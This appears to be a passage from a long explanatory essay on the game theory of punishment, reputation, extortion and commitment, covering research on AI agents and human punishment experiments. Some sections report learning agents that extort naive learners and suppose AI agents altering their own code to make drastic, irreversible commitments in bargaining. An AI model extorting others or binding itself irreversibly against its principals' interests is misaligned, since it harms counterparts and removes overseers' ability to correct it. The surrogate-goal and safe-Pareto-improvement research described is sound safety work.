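A player that defects during cooperation gets 3, then 0, and then the payoffs from renewed cooperation, a sequence worth 9.4 in total. If it refuses penance, it gets 1 instead of 0 but must still do the penance in the next round. The victim has an incentive to punish because punishing gives it 3. This code also works whenever δ is at least one half, so endless punishment deters no better here than a single round of penance.

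Penance is an example of a stick followed by a carrot, because the defector accepts a bad round to get back to good ones. Goldlücke and Kranz (2015) study a wider class of games in which the situation may change over time, players may have only imperfect public evidence of each other's actions, and players can pay each other. They find that penal codes with this structure are enough to reach every payoff possible in a broad class of equilibria.

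### Leaving the punishment to somebody else

When several players in a group can punish, each would prefer that another do it, because punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff. Leaving punishment to others is called second-order free-riding. Suppose one player free-rides in the three-player public goods game, and each of the two contributors can give up 1 to reduce the free-rider's payoff by 2. If at least one of them punishes, all three players contribute from then on. If neither does, contributions stop for good. With δ at 0.8, renewed cooperation is worth 0.5 per round to each contributor over four expected rounds, or 2 in total.

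Suppose either of two agents can punish a free-rider by giving up 1 unit of payoff, and punishment by either one gains each of them 2. Each would rather punish than let the free-rider escape, but would prefer that the other did it. If they can't settle who should punish, there is an equilibrium in which each does so half the time, and the free-rider escapes a quarter of the time. With ten potential punishers and the same stakes, the free-rider would escape 46% of the time. Adding potential punishers makes punishment less likely because each has more reason to hope that another will act.

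A penal code gives players a reason to punish by naming who must do it and treating a refusal as an offence. Everyone has to see who defected, who was supposed to respond and whether that player did, and a failure to act is usually harder to observe than an action. A group can avoid this problem by having everyone withhold contributions, which leaves the punishers no worse off once they expect the others to withhold too, but also hurts those who did nothing wrong. People often pay to punish even without a code that makes it worthwhile.

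### Why not start again?

Even a credible punishment may not deter defection if the players can agree to abandon it. When δ is 0.8, each player under grim trigger expects a total of 5 from the round after a defection onward, but both would expect 10 if they agreed to resume cooperating. If they can talk to each other, they have good reason to make that agreement, and a player who foresees it can defect without fear of punishment. Equilibrium doesn't rule this out, because it requires only that no player can gain by deviating alone.

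The rule under which the victim gives up some of its own payoff to punish has the same weakness, since the victim expects 7 if it punishes and 8 if both agents agree to skip the punishment. The round of penance avoids this weakness. A victim that accepts the penance expects 3 now and 8 later, for a total of 11, but only 10 if the agents start again at once. The victim would therefore refuse to renegotiate, even though the defector would like to.

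A punishment is therefore more robust if the victim gains from it, as with compensation paid to the victim, than if the victim must sacrifice some of its own payoff to reduce the defector's. For agents that can negotiate, whether the victim gains may matter more than how severe the punishment is, since an agent persuasive enough to arrange cooperation is probably also persuasive enough to talk its way out of a penalty that nobody wants to impose.

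### Mistakes and misreadings

So far, we have assumed that every defection is deliberate and correctly observed. Suppose instead that in 5% of rounds both players see a defection that didn't happen, and that this error doesn't affect the round's payoffs. Under grim trigger, the first error ends cooperation for good. When δ is 0.99 and the players expect a hundred rounds, their average payoff falls from 2 to about 1.17, which wipes out more than four fifths of the gain from cooperation. When δ is 0.8 and they expect only five rounds, the average falls only to about 1.8. Longer relationships strengthen grim trigger's threat, but they also allow more time for an error to trigger the punishment.

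Tit-for-tat, a less drastic strategy, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Kreps and colleagues note that it won Robert Axelrod's tournament of strategies for the prisoner's dilemma. But if two players use it and one defects by mistake, the other retaliates in the next round, and they keep taking turns defecting. Each then averages 1.5 per round until another mistake interrupts the pattern.

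The threat in tit-for-tat is also less credible than it looks, because a self-interested player facing tit-for-tat would forgive a defection rather than retaliate. With δ at 0.8, a victim that retaliates starts this alternation and expects a total of 8.3, while one that overlooks the defection restores cooperation and expects 10.

One remedy is to forgive some defections at random. Suppose a player always answers cooperation with cooperation, and answers defection with cooperation with probability *g*. Cooperating against this player costs 1 now. It also raises the chance that the player cooperates in the next round from *g* to 1, and that cooperation is worth 2. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if

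2δ(1 − *g*) ≥ 1.

With δ at 0.8, the player can forgive up to 37.5% of defections without making it profitable for its partner to defect. At exactly that rate, its partner does equally well by cooperating or defecting, whatever has happened before. If both players use this rate, neither loses by retaliating when the strategy calls for it, so the threat is credible. This balance is delicate, however, because it requires both players to know δ and the payoffs.

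Penance works well when a player defects by mistake. That player cooperates for one round while the other defects, and then both cooperate again. Penance fails when the players disagree about what happened. If one wrongly believes that the other defected, it defects and expects the other to accept this as punishment, but the other sees an unprovoked defection. Random forgiveness helps in both cases because the players don't need to agree on who was at fault. Agents can use penance, the more precise rule, if they share a reliable record of their actions. If they must infer each other's actions from the results, they would need some random forgiveness.

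### The chain-store paradox

Backward induction undermines deterrence as much as it does cooperation. Selten (1974) made this point with the example of a fictitious shop in *The Chain Store Paradox*, a working paper published as a journal article in 1978.

In the standard version, a chain store has branches in twenty towns. In one town after another, a local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. If the competitor stays out, it gets 1 and the chain gets 5. If it enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each 2, or start a price war, which gives each 0.

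Fighting early entrants to deter the rest seems sensible for the chain. If it deterred the first seventeen competitors and shared the market with the last three, it would earn 91. Even if ten of the seventeen entered and had to be fought, it would earn 41, compared with 40 from sharing in every town.

In the last town, though, the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it will share, and the competitor will enter. A fight in the nineteenth town could not change what happens in the twentieth, so the chain will share there too, and so on back to the first. By backward induction, every competitor enters and the chain never fights. Selten did not think well-informed players would behave like this. He concluded that explaining human behavior requires a theory of limited rationality, in which people do not always act on their most careful reasoning.

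Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out an odd implication of the standard argument. Even if the chain had fought every entrant so far, the next would still expect it to share the market, because the chain's payoffs are common knowledge. Real firms are less sure of each other. Milgrom and Roberts cite early twentieth-century government inquiries that found shipping lines using "fighting ships" to undercut newcomers, and they suggest that anyone thinking of entering an industry with such a history would at least consider that incumbents might do the same again.

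### What a small doubt can do

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, changed one assumption by having the competitors think there is a small probability that the chain enjoys fighting. An ordinary chain, which would prefer to share any single market, now has a reason to fight, because fighting keeps competitors unsure whether it is ordinary. If it ever shares, everyone will know that it is, and every later competitor will enter.

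Even a small doubt about whether the chain enjoys fighting can deter many competitors. Suppose a competitor gains 0.5 if it enters and the chain shares the market, loses 0.5 if the chain fights, and gets 0 if it stays out. It will enter only if the probability of a fight is at most one half. A chain that enjoys fighting would certainly fight, so each time a competitor enters under this condition and the chain fights, the probability that the chain enjoys fighting at least doubles. If that probability starts at one in a thousand, ten doublings would take it above 1, so at most ten competitors can ever risk entering. In the equilibrium that Kreps and Wilson calculated, they are the last ones in line. Every competitor stays out while more than ten towns remain, whether there are twenty towns in total or a thousand.

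The chain seldom has to fight in such an equilibrium. Milgrom and Roberts modelled the doubt differently and found that as it shrinks towards zero, so does the probability of a fight, but the threat still deters.

Kreps and colleagues applied the idea to a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds. The column player thinks there is a small probability that the row player can only play tit-for-tat. A self-interested row player will then imitate tit-for-tat, because an unprovoked defection would reveal that it is self-interested and both would defect from then on. The column player can therefore count on the row player to return its cooperation, at least for a while. With the shared payoffs and a probability of one in ten, their proof guarantees that the row player will keep imitating tit-for-tat as long as more than 82 rounds remain. They describe their bounds as loose, so the imitation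 should last considerably longer. The number of rounds with any defection has a limit that does not depend on the length of the game, so a long enough game is almost entirely cooperative. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, later tested the model on people and judged it a good predictor.

The kind of doubt matters as much as the amount. If the column player suspects that the row player enjoys mutual cooperation, but everyone knows that the column player does not, both defect throughout. Kreps and colleagues found that this kind of doubt can sustain cooperation only if each player has it about the other, and even then cooperation is just one of several equilibria.

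Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could get any result by cleverly choosing the small doubt that players have about one another. Four years later, Fudenberg and Maskin largely confirmed this. They could reproduce every outcome the folk theorem allows by varying the kind of irrationality that players suspect, while keeping its probability as small as they liked. In theory, then, reputation can sustain deterrence even when players know which round is the last, but predicting what particular agents will do requires evidence of what they suspect about one another.

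Reputation can also lead to losses when both sides have one to protect. In another version of the chain-store game, the chain faces the same competitor in every town, and neither is certain of the other's payoffs. The competitor now has a reason to keep entering, to persuade the chain that it will never give up. Kreps and Wilson compare the result to a game of chicken. Both sides take losses round after round, each hoping that the other will yield first. Once this contest is fully under way, an ordinary player on either side expects no net gain from it, because the expected prize for winning only just offsets the losses from holding out.

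Doubt about how an agent will act and code that others can read are to some extent substitutes as deterrents. If competitors could read a chain's decision rule and found that it would share the market, the chain would lose the deterrent that uncertainty gives it. But it could also install a rule that does fight entrants, and competitors could verify that.

### Signals that are worth their cost to only one type

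A reputation forms slowly, and a player may want others to trust it from the first round. Saying "I will cooperate" does not help, because a defector would say the same. Michael Spence gave the standard answer in his work on job markets in the 1970s. An employer who cannot observe ability can still learn something about it from a qualification that less able people find harder to obtain, even if the qualification teaches nothing useful. More generally, an act is informative when it is worthwhile for one type of player but not for another.

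The shared payoffs let us calculate what such a signal would have to cost. Suppose each player is either a reciprocator, which cooperates as long as its partner does, or a defector, which always defects. Without trust, both players defect and get 1. In a single meeting, a trusted reciprocator gets 2, a gain of 1, while a trusted defector gets 3, a gain of 2. No flat fee can screen out defectors, because a defector would pay any fee that a reciprocator would. A fee of 1.5, for example, would attract only defectors.

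Now suppose that play continues with probability 0.8 after each round and that a cheated partner never trusts the defector again. A reciprocator gains 1 per round over an expected five rounds, or 5 in all. A defector gains 2 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Any fee between 2 and 5 is therefore worth paying only for a reciprocator.

For a general δ, the reciprocator's gain is 1/(1 − δ), which exceeds the defector's gain of 2 only if δ is above one half. Grim trigger has the same threshold, so a flat fee cannot sustain cooperation in relationships that are too short for ordinary retaliation. The fee is useful for reassuring partners who do not know whether they have met a reciprocator or a defector. It must also apply to each new identity. Otherwise a defector could return under a new name without paying again and gain 2 from every partner it cheated, and software agents may be able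 to get new names easily.

The fee, at just over 2, takes two fifths of what the reciprocator gains from being trusted, and it is wasted if nobody benefits from it. A deposit that the player loses only if it defects is cheaper. If the deposit is 2.5, a trusted defector ends a single meeting with 0.5, less than the 1 it would get by staying away. The reciprocator keeps its deposit and gains the full 1. This works even if the players never meet again, but somebody must detect the defection and withhold the money.

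Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two costly signals that a leader can send in a crisis. Leaders can sink costs, for instance by paying to mobilize troops, or tie their hands by creating a penalty they will suffer only if they fail to follow through. Fearon's main example of tying hands is a public threat that voters would punish the leader for abandoning. His earlier article, *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), models these "audience costs" as growing the longer a public confrontation lasts. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon's distinction with separating signalling from commitment, which scholars of international relations had often confused. Both signals change what others believe about the sender, but tying hands also changes what the sender will want to do later.

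Real acts often do both. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, notes that mobilizing troops costs money and also makes victory more likely, which makes backing down less attractive. He also argues that Fearon's two categories leave out two others. Costs can fall now or later, and they can be fixed or depend on what the sender does, which gives four combinations:

| | Fixed | Depends on following through |
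|---|---|---|
| **Paid now** | Sunk cost, such as an entry fee | Reducible cost, such as a refundable deposit |
| **Paid later** | Instalment cost, such as a regular subscription | Tied hands, such as a penalty for breach |

In the worked example, instalments separate reciprocators from defectors only if both are bound to keep paying, so that the total again lies between 2 and 5. A reciprocator gains 1 per round and so would pay up to 1 per round for trust. Without a binding commitment, a defector could pay the first instalment, gain 2 by defecting and then stop paying. Quek argues more generally that a sender who can stop paying may need to commit to future instalments to make them credible.

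In the equilibrium of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, meaning that they never send one and then back down when challenged. They do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though being able to tie their hands creates a greater risk of war. A leader who would be hurt by retreating is more convincing, but is also less able to retreat if the other side does not give way.

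## When the power to commit makes outcomes worse

A player that can make binding promises can also make binding demands. Suppose one player in the shared dilemma commits to defecting half the time if the other always cooperates, and to always defecting otherwise. A victim that gives in gets 2 half the time and 0 the other half, averaging 1, while the extorter averages 2.5. A victim that refuses faces certain defection, so it defects too and also gets 1. If the extorter instead defected only 40% of the time, the victim would average 1.2 by giving in, which is better than refusing, and the extorter would still average 2.4.

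This is one of the lopsided outcomes that the commitment folk theorem allows. Like the copying rule that gives both players 2, it requires a binding rule that the other player can inspect. Nobody can be sure that a device that supports the fair rule won't also support the unfair one.

If both players make the demand, neither always cooperates, so both rules call for defection and each player gets 1. In the prisoner's dilemma that is no worse than having no commitments, but in other games it can be worse.

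### Extortion in repeated play

In a repeated game, the extorter can make its demand through its ordinary moves. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that one player can force a fixed, unfair relation between the two players' scores, whatever the other player does.

With the shared payoffs, one such strategy is to answer cooperation with cooperation 80% of the time and to answer defection with defection always. If the victim cooperates in a fraction *c* of rounds, the extorter cooperates in 0.8*c* of them in the long run. A player gets 1, plus 2 when the other cooperates, minus 1 when it cooperates itself, so the averages are

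extorter: 1 + 2*c* − 0.8*c* = 1 + 1.2*c*

victim: 1 + 1.6*c* − *c* = 1 + 0.6*c*.

The extorter's gain over the mutual-defection payoff is always twice the victim's. A victim that adjusts its play to raise its own score will end up cooperating in every round, averaging 1.6 per round while the extorter averages 2.2. Press and Dyson concluded that giving in is the best response for such a victim.

That conclusion assumes that only the victim adapts. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) examines what an adapting extorter would do against an opponent with a fixed strategy. Suppose the victim always cooperates after the extorter cooperates and forgives a quarter of its defections at random. The long-run averages are as follows.

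| How often the extorter returns cooperation | Extorter | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1 |
| 80% | 1.75 | 1.375 |
| 100% | 2 | 2 |

The extorter now does best by dropping its demand. Chen and Fu found several classes of strategies with this effect, which they call "unbending". But against an extorter that never adapts, this victim gets 1.375 by resisting, less than the 1.6 it could get by giving in. Who wins depends on which player is more firmly committed.

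Extorters also do badly against each other, because two of them eventually defect in the same round and never cooperate again. Chen and Fu note that this tends to keep extortion from spreading in large evolving populations, but it can succeed in small ones.

People also resist extortion. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched participants with either an extortionate or a generous partner. The extorters outscored every person they played but earned less than the generous partners, because people refused to cooperate fully with them. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try to extort each other but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. Unequal power helps extorters. In *Asymmetric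 Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, where the weaker player could be replaced, stronger players who extorted averaged 27.1 cents, while those who didn't averaged 22.1.

A simple learning algorithm has no sense of fairness and adapts much as Press and Dyson assumed. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) describes agents trained to take account of how their opponents learn. These agents extorted naive learners, using strategies close to Press and Dyson's, but cooperated fully with each other. An agent that just follows its rewards is therefore probably easier to extort than a person, at least for an opponent that takes account of how it learns.

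### The race to commit first

If the firmer player wins, each has a reason to commit before the other does. The standard illustration is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use these payoffs:

| | Other dares | Other swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
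| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

A player that visibly binds itself to dare gets 5, because the other then yields, preferring 1 to −9. If both bind themselves to dare before either sees the other's commitment, both get −9.

How much risk of a crash a player should accept depends on what it expects to happen if it waits. If it expects both to swerve, committing is better only when the chance that the other has already committed unseen is below one in six. If it expects the other to commit soon anyway, waiting gives it a payoff of only 1. Committing is then better whenever that chance is below two in seven, so a player that fears coming second will accept nearly twice the risk of a crash.

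People who worry about commitment races argue that advanced AI agents could be especially prone to them. An agent that judges every choice by its consequences will give in when another agent makes a commitment it can't undo, so others gain by committing against it. The other side may also commit while an agent is still studying it, so agents bind themselves early, when they know least about whom they will meet. Even defensive commitments can conflict. Two agents might each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, and discover later that they define fairness differently. AI agents may also be able to make drastic commitments on short notice more easily than people can, by altering their own code.

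Even agents that can make conditional commitments may not agree to back down when their demands clash. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, considers two AIs that each lock in a demand for 60% of some resource before verifying what the other has done. Either could have promised to withdraw its demand if the two clashed, but each may fear that the other would see this promise and exploit it by demanding more.

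Agents that can read each other's code can still make incompatible commitments. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting between their principals. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth the reverse, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, the meeting doesn't happen and both principals get 0. Each assistant might believe that the other's program will probably yield to an inflexible one, and so submit a program that always chooses its own principal's preferred slot. Both principals then get 0, because neither program contains an instruction to respond to what it reads in the other.

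The main objection to this argument is that a sensible agent wouldn't give in so readily. In Chicken, a player could adopt a policy of daring back against a committed opponent slightly more than one time in seven. The opponent would then average less than 3 from committing, so it would have no reason to commit. If such policies were common, agents that committed early would tend to get into fights.

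This policy works if the opponent learns of it before committing. An opponent that expected the other player to give in will already have committed, and resisting then yields an average of about −0.4, compared with 1 for swerving. The policy also requires some agreement about which demands deserve resistance. So the objection shows that a race isn't inevitable among agents that understand each other, but it is less reassuring about strangers.

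Commitments are dangerous when agents can verify them only after a delay, because two agents can make conflicting commitments before either learns of the other's. If agents could verify commitments instantly, they would see an existing commitment before making one that conflicts with it. A commitment that nobody can ever check wins no concessions. A registry could help by making every commitment provisional for a fixed period, then letting each agent confirm or cancel its own after seeing the others, though agents might then compete over how they use that period.

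### Threats carried out by mistake

A deterrent can fail even when no one is attempting extortion. Schelling remarked that a successful threat never has to be carried out, which is true only if the threatener never mistakes cooperation for defection.

Suppose a device reliably punishes defectors but also punishes cooperators by mistake 2% of the time, and each penalty lowers the punisher's payoff by half as much as the target's. With a penalty of 4, each player gets 2 − 0.08 − 0.04 = 1.88 from mutual cooperation. With a penalty of 100, each gets 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, which is less than they would get from mutual defection without the device. Both penalties deter defection, so the larger one only increases the losses from mistaken punishment.

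An automatic device's threat to punish is credible because the device can't hold back. But this means it also punishes after a doubtful alarm, when a punisher free to choose might not.

A threat can also fail when its target misjudges the threatener's resolve. Suppose the threatener is certain to impose a penalty of 4, but the other player puts the chance at one in five. That player then expects 3 − 0.8 = 2.2 from defecting against a cooperator, which is more than the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation. It defects and ends with −1, while the threatener, already down to 0, loses another 2 by punishing it. Both acted reasonably given their beliefs. Talking may not correct the mistaken belief because, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out, players of Chicken have an incentive to claim that they expect to win, whatever they really think.

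### Commitments that make a clash less costly

In Chicken, both players could avoid a clash by agreeing beforehand to bind themselves to swerve, which would give them 3 each. But if each is confident of daring while the other swerves, each expects 5 and will refuse the compromise.

A safe Pareto improvement avoids this disagreement. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this holds no matter how the parties would otherwise have bargained, so they can accept it without agreeing on who would have won.

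Sauerberg and Oesterheld construct one for a version of Chicken in which the second player has a third option, conceding, that gives the first player 8 and itself 0. It would never choose this, since swerving always pays it more. The players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper instead of acting directly, and bind themselves to turn each pair of answers into real actions and payments. If the first writes "dare" and the second "swerve", for example, the second concedes and the first pays it 3. The full set of payoffs becomes:

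| | Other writes "dare" | Other writes "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| **Write "dare"** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **Write "swerve"** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

Every new payoff is half the original plus 2.5. No player does worse in any cell, and the incentives are unchanged. For example, in the equilibrium where both players randomize, each still dares one time in six. If the players had agreed to rule out crashes altogether, daring would have become safer and both might have dared more often. They can expect the same behavior as before because a crash is still proportionally as bad.

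The construction assumes that players never choose an action that another always beats, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states the second assumption formally. Both are plausible for careful reasoners, but a language model might respond to the wording of a game as well as its structure, in which case the guarantee would fail.

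Without the option to concede, every outcome of this Chicken except the crash is worth 6 in total, so payments between the players cannot improve the game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that the players sell a security to an outsider. If both players write "dare", they actually swerve but pay a total of 24 to whoever holds the security, which leaves each at −9, the same as in a crash. An outsider who expects both to write "dare" one time in 36 would pay up to two thirds of a unit for the security. The players split the price and keep it whatever happens. They must not commit to anything else before the sale, because they could then raise the price by making a clash more likely.

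### What the players must believe

Each player must want to take part in a safe Pareto improvement, even if everyone would gain from it. DiGiovanni and colleagues studied whether players would, in the case of programs that read each other's code. They assumed only that each player does its best given its own beliefs, which may be wrong, and not that the players are in equilibrium.

Their renegotiating program contains an ordinary program as its default. When it meets another renegotiator, it works out what the two defaults would do. If the result is wasteful, each program proposes a replacement that is at least as good for both. If the proposals match, the programs adopt that replacement. Otherwise they carry out the defaults. In the meeting example, two assistants that insist on different slots could fall back to slot 3 and get 1 each instead of 0.

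Each player must be certain that the other's program will not punish a willingness to renegotiate, meaning that if no deal results, it will treat the player's renegotiating program exactly as it would have treated the default program. Renegotiating then does no harm if it fails and helps if it succeeds, so no player prefers to go without it.

The players may still propose different replacements, which would bring back the original bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program name a set of acceptable outcomes, adjusted to the other's program. They prove that a player loses nothing by including outcomes that give the other only its minimum, as long as the player also believes the other won't respond by withdrawing outcomes the player wanted. A player's minimum is the least it could get in any efficient outcome, or what it would have got anyway if that is more. An outcome is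 efficient if no other is better for one player without being worse for another. If both players make these offers, each is sure of getting at least its minimum.

In the meeting example and in Chicken, the minimum is 1, so a failed negotiation is no worse than giving in completely and much better than −9. In the shared prisoner's dilemma, though, the minimum is 0, because cooperating while the other defects counts as efficient. A player can secure more than that by defecting, so the guarantee is worthless there. Two extorters whose demands clash could still renegotiate from 1 each to 2 each, but only if both propose it. A victim that has given in to a demand for 2.5 gets no help, because that outcome is already efficient. Safe Pareto improvements reduce the damage from incompatible demands but do not change bargaining power.

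DiGiovanni's agenda lists further weaknesses. The proof has the players commit independently, so it doesn't yet cover an agent that announces its commitment first to influence the other. It also requires agents to verify how the other's program would have responded to different code. Agents may also demand more if a clash would do less damage, much as insurance can encourage carelessness. They could address this by taking part only if the other side demands the same things it would have demanded without the agreement. Agents could also lose the opportunity by making crude, irreversible commitments before anyone has considered the alternative.

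### Teaching models to redirect threats

A surrogate goal is a simpler kind of safe Pareto improvement. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business unless its owner leaves the market. The owner could make its AI agent care as much about preventing the rival from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. A threat to burn the money would then be as likely to succeed as a threat to run the advertisements. If the agent refuses and the rival burns the money, the owner loses nothing. DiGiovanni suggests making the agent care slightly more about the burning, so that the rival prefers to make that threat.

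Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, ran the first experiments on giving language models such goals. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and tested whether models gave in to both equally often. One method explained the surrogate goal in the prompt. Another trained the model further on examples of the desired responses (fine-tuning). A third used separate prompts to detect a money-burning threat, translate it into the ordinary threat and respond to the translation, so the prompt for the final decision didn't include the original threat.

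Fine-tuning matched the responses best. The three-step method was nearly as good, and the simple prompt was far worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most about 1–5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning.

The experiments used older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. In preliminary tests, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the prompts told them not to. No scenario included a live opponent deciding which threat to make. The results therefore show that developers can make a model treat two threats alike, but they don't show that a threatener would believe this and switch to the harmless threat.

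DiGiovanni finds that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given substantial background material. The Center on Long-Term Risk, the research group behind the agenda, plans to test whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer ones, first in conversation and later in negotiations between agents.

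## Experiments in which people punish defectors

In theory, *q*, the chance that the punisher follows through, is zero when self-interested players meet for the last time. People in experiments punish anyway, and others cooperate much more when punishment is possible.

### Punishing for nothing in return

*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) reports an experiment that many later studies copy. In it, 112 students in Zurich played a public goods game in groups of four. Each received 20 tokens per round and could put any number of them into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 to each member, so a contributor lost 0.6 on each token while the group gained 0.6. Everyone earned 32 if all four contributed everything, and 20 if nobody contributed.

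Participants played ten rounds of this game and ten rounds of a version with a second stage, in which they saw each other's contributions and could assign up to ten punishment points to each of the others. Each point removed 10% of the target's earnings from that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, three cost 4, and ten cost 30. If three full contributors each spend 1 token to assign one point to a lone free-rider, the free-rider's earnings fall from 44 tokens to 30.8, less than the 32 they would have earned by contributing fully.

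Ten of the groups kept the same members throughout, while the other 72 participants changed groups at random after every round. Average contributions, out of 20, were as follows.

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| **Changing groups, all rounds** | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| **Changing groups, last round** | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| **Fixed groups, all rounds** | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| **Fixed groups, last round** | 3.2 | 18.2 |

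If everyone cared only about money and knew that everyone else did too, backward induction would predict zero for every number in the table. Backward induction is hardly needed for this prediction in the changing groups, since participants had less than a 0.05% chance of meeting the same three people in the next round. Fehr and Gächter also ran sessions in which that chance was exactly zero, and behavior did not differ significantly.

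People also could not punish to build a reputation or signal trustworthiness, because the screen listed the other members' contributions in a new random order each round and never showed who had punished whom. They kept punishing anyway. Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, charted Fehr and Gächter's data and found that sanctions levelled off at about 0.6 per person per round.

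Members were also punished more the further they fell below the others' average contribution. Each token of shortfall brought about 0.42 extra points in the fixed groups and 0.24 in the changing ones. A member with average earnings would lose roughly 1.3 tokens to those points in the fixed groups and 0.65 in the changing ones, while saving 0.6 by withholding the token. Falling short was therefore clearly unprofitable in the fixed groups and close to break-even in the changing ones, which probably helps explain why only the fixed groups came close to full contributions.

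### Anger in place of self-interest

Fehr and Gächter suggested that people strongly dislike being the "sucker" who contributes while others free-ride. In a second experiment, published in 2002, they attributed the punishing to negative emotions towards defectors and called it "altruistic punishment". Elster (2005) points out that this label describes consequences. The punisher pays and the free-rider's later partners benefit, but the punisher may not have been thinking of those partners.

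Deterrence depends less on why someone punishes than on whether others can count on the punishment. Anger raises *q*, as Schelling's paid agent would. An AI agent that maximizes its own payoff has no such motive, and these experiments give no reason to think it would punish at a loss. A language model might learn to do so from human writing, but only experiments on language models can show whether it does.

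We learn more from the experiments about how an institution works once some members punish at a loss, whatever their motives. A developer could program an agent to punish free-riders and would then face many of the problems that arise among people. Even so, Fehr and Gächter's results come from a favorable case, because everyone saw every contribution exactly, so the chance of detection *d* was 1.

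### What the threat gains and the punishing costs

Some of the effect comes before anyone has punished. Six of the fixed groups first played ten rounds without punishment, and their contributions jumped in the first round with a punishment stage. All six contributed more in that round than they had at the start of the experiment.

In *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation*, Fudenberg and Pathak separated the threat of punishment from the experience of it by hiding punishments from their targets until the end of the session. Participants still paid to punish, and they cooperated as much as when they learned about punishments after each round. Fehr and Gächter had concluded that a group needs actual punishments to make the threat fully credible. The two findings are compatible if people arrive already expecting others to punish because they have lived among people all their lives. An unfamiliar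 AI agent could not rely on that expectation, so it would have to punish visibly for a while or let others inspect its decision rule.

Carrying out the threat is expensive, and in Fehr and Gächter's experiment the option to punish at first reduced earnings compared with the game without it. In the fixed groups, earnings were higher with the option from the fourth round on, and roughly 20% higher by the last round. In the changing groups, they were higher only in the last two rounds, reaching roughly 10% in the last.

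Without the losses from punishment, contributions in the last round would have raised average earnings from 21.9 to 30.9 tokens (41%) in the fixed groups and from 21.1 to 27.4 tokens (30%) in the changing groups. Even after nine rounds of practice, punishment used up about half of this gain in the fixed groups and about two thirds in the changing groups.

In two-player games, the costs of punishment can cancel the whole gain from the extra cooperation it produces. In *Winners don't punish* (Dreber, Rand and colleagues, 2008), 104 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a 0.75 probability of continuing after each round. A cooperator paid 1 to give the other player 2, or 3 in a second version, and a defector took 1 from the other player. Some participants had a third option in each round, paying 1 to make the other player lose 4.

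The option to punish raised cooperation from 21% to 52% of choices in the first version and from 43% to 60% in the second. Average earnings did not change significantly in either. Punishments made up only 7.6% of choices in the first version and 5.8% in the second, but each one reduced the two players' combined earnings by 5 units, while an act of cooperation in the first version raised them by only 1. In that version, cooperation added 0.52 units per choice and punishment removed 0.38, leaving an average of 0.14, compared with 0.21 without the option to punish.

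People who punished more tended to earn less, and in the first version the five highest earners never punished. Dreber and colleagues checked whether the highest earners had simply met nicer partners, and found that high earners tended to respond to a defection by defecting, while low earners tended to respond by punishing. Participants chose whether to punish, so the correlation doesn't show how much a given person would have gained by stopping. High earners may also have benefited from partners who cooperated because someone else had punished them, which would be second-order free-riding.

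Players in this game could already punish each other effectively, and at little cost, by defecting. Between two players, defection always harms the right person, but in a larger group it also harms cooperators, so there is more reason to pay for a penalty that falls only on the free-rider. The advice never to punish is therefore better supported for pairs of agents than for groups.

Punishment also becomes more worthwhile over time, because an effective threat has to be carried out less and less often. Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008) had groups of three play a public goods game for 50 rounds. They concluded, in a passage that Reason quotes, that punishment left groups and individuals better off in the long run because its costs "become negligible". According to National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end*, earnings dropped sharply in the final round, when people could free-ride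 or punish without consequences. The review *An Evolutionary Perspective on the Long-Term Efficiency of Costly Punishment* finds support for long-run gains in fieldwork on hunter-gatherers and on communities that manage shared resources. Agents that meet for only a few rounds would bear the early losses from punishment without reaching the later gains.

### Punishing people who cooperate

Most of the early experiments took place in the United States and Western Europe. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran the same game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, from Boston to Muscat. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Each deduction point cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3.

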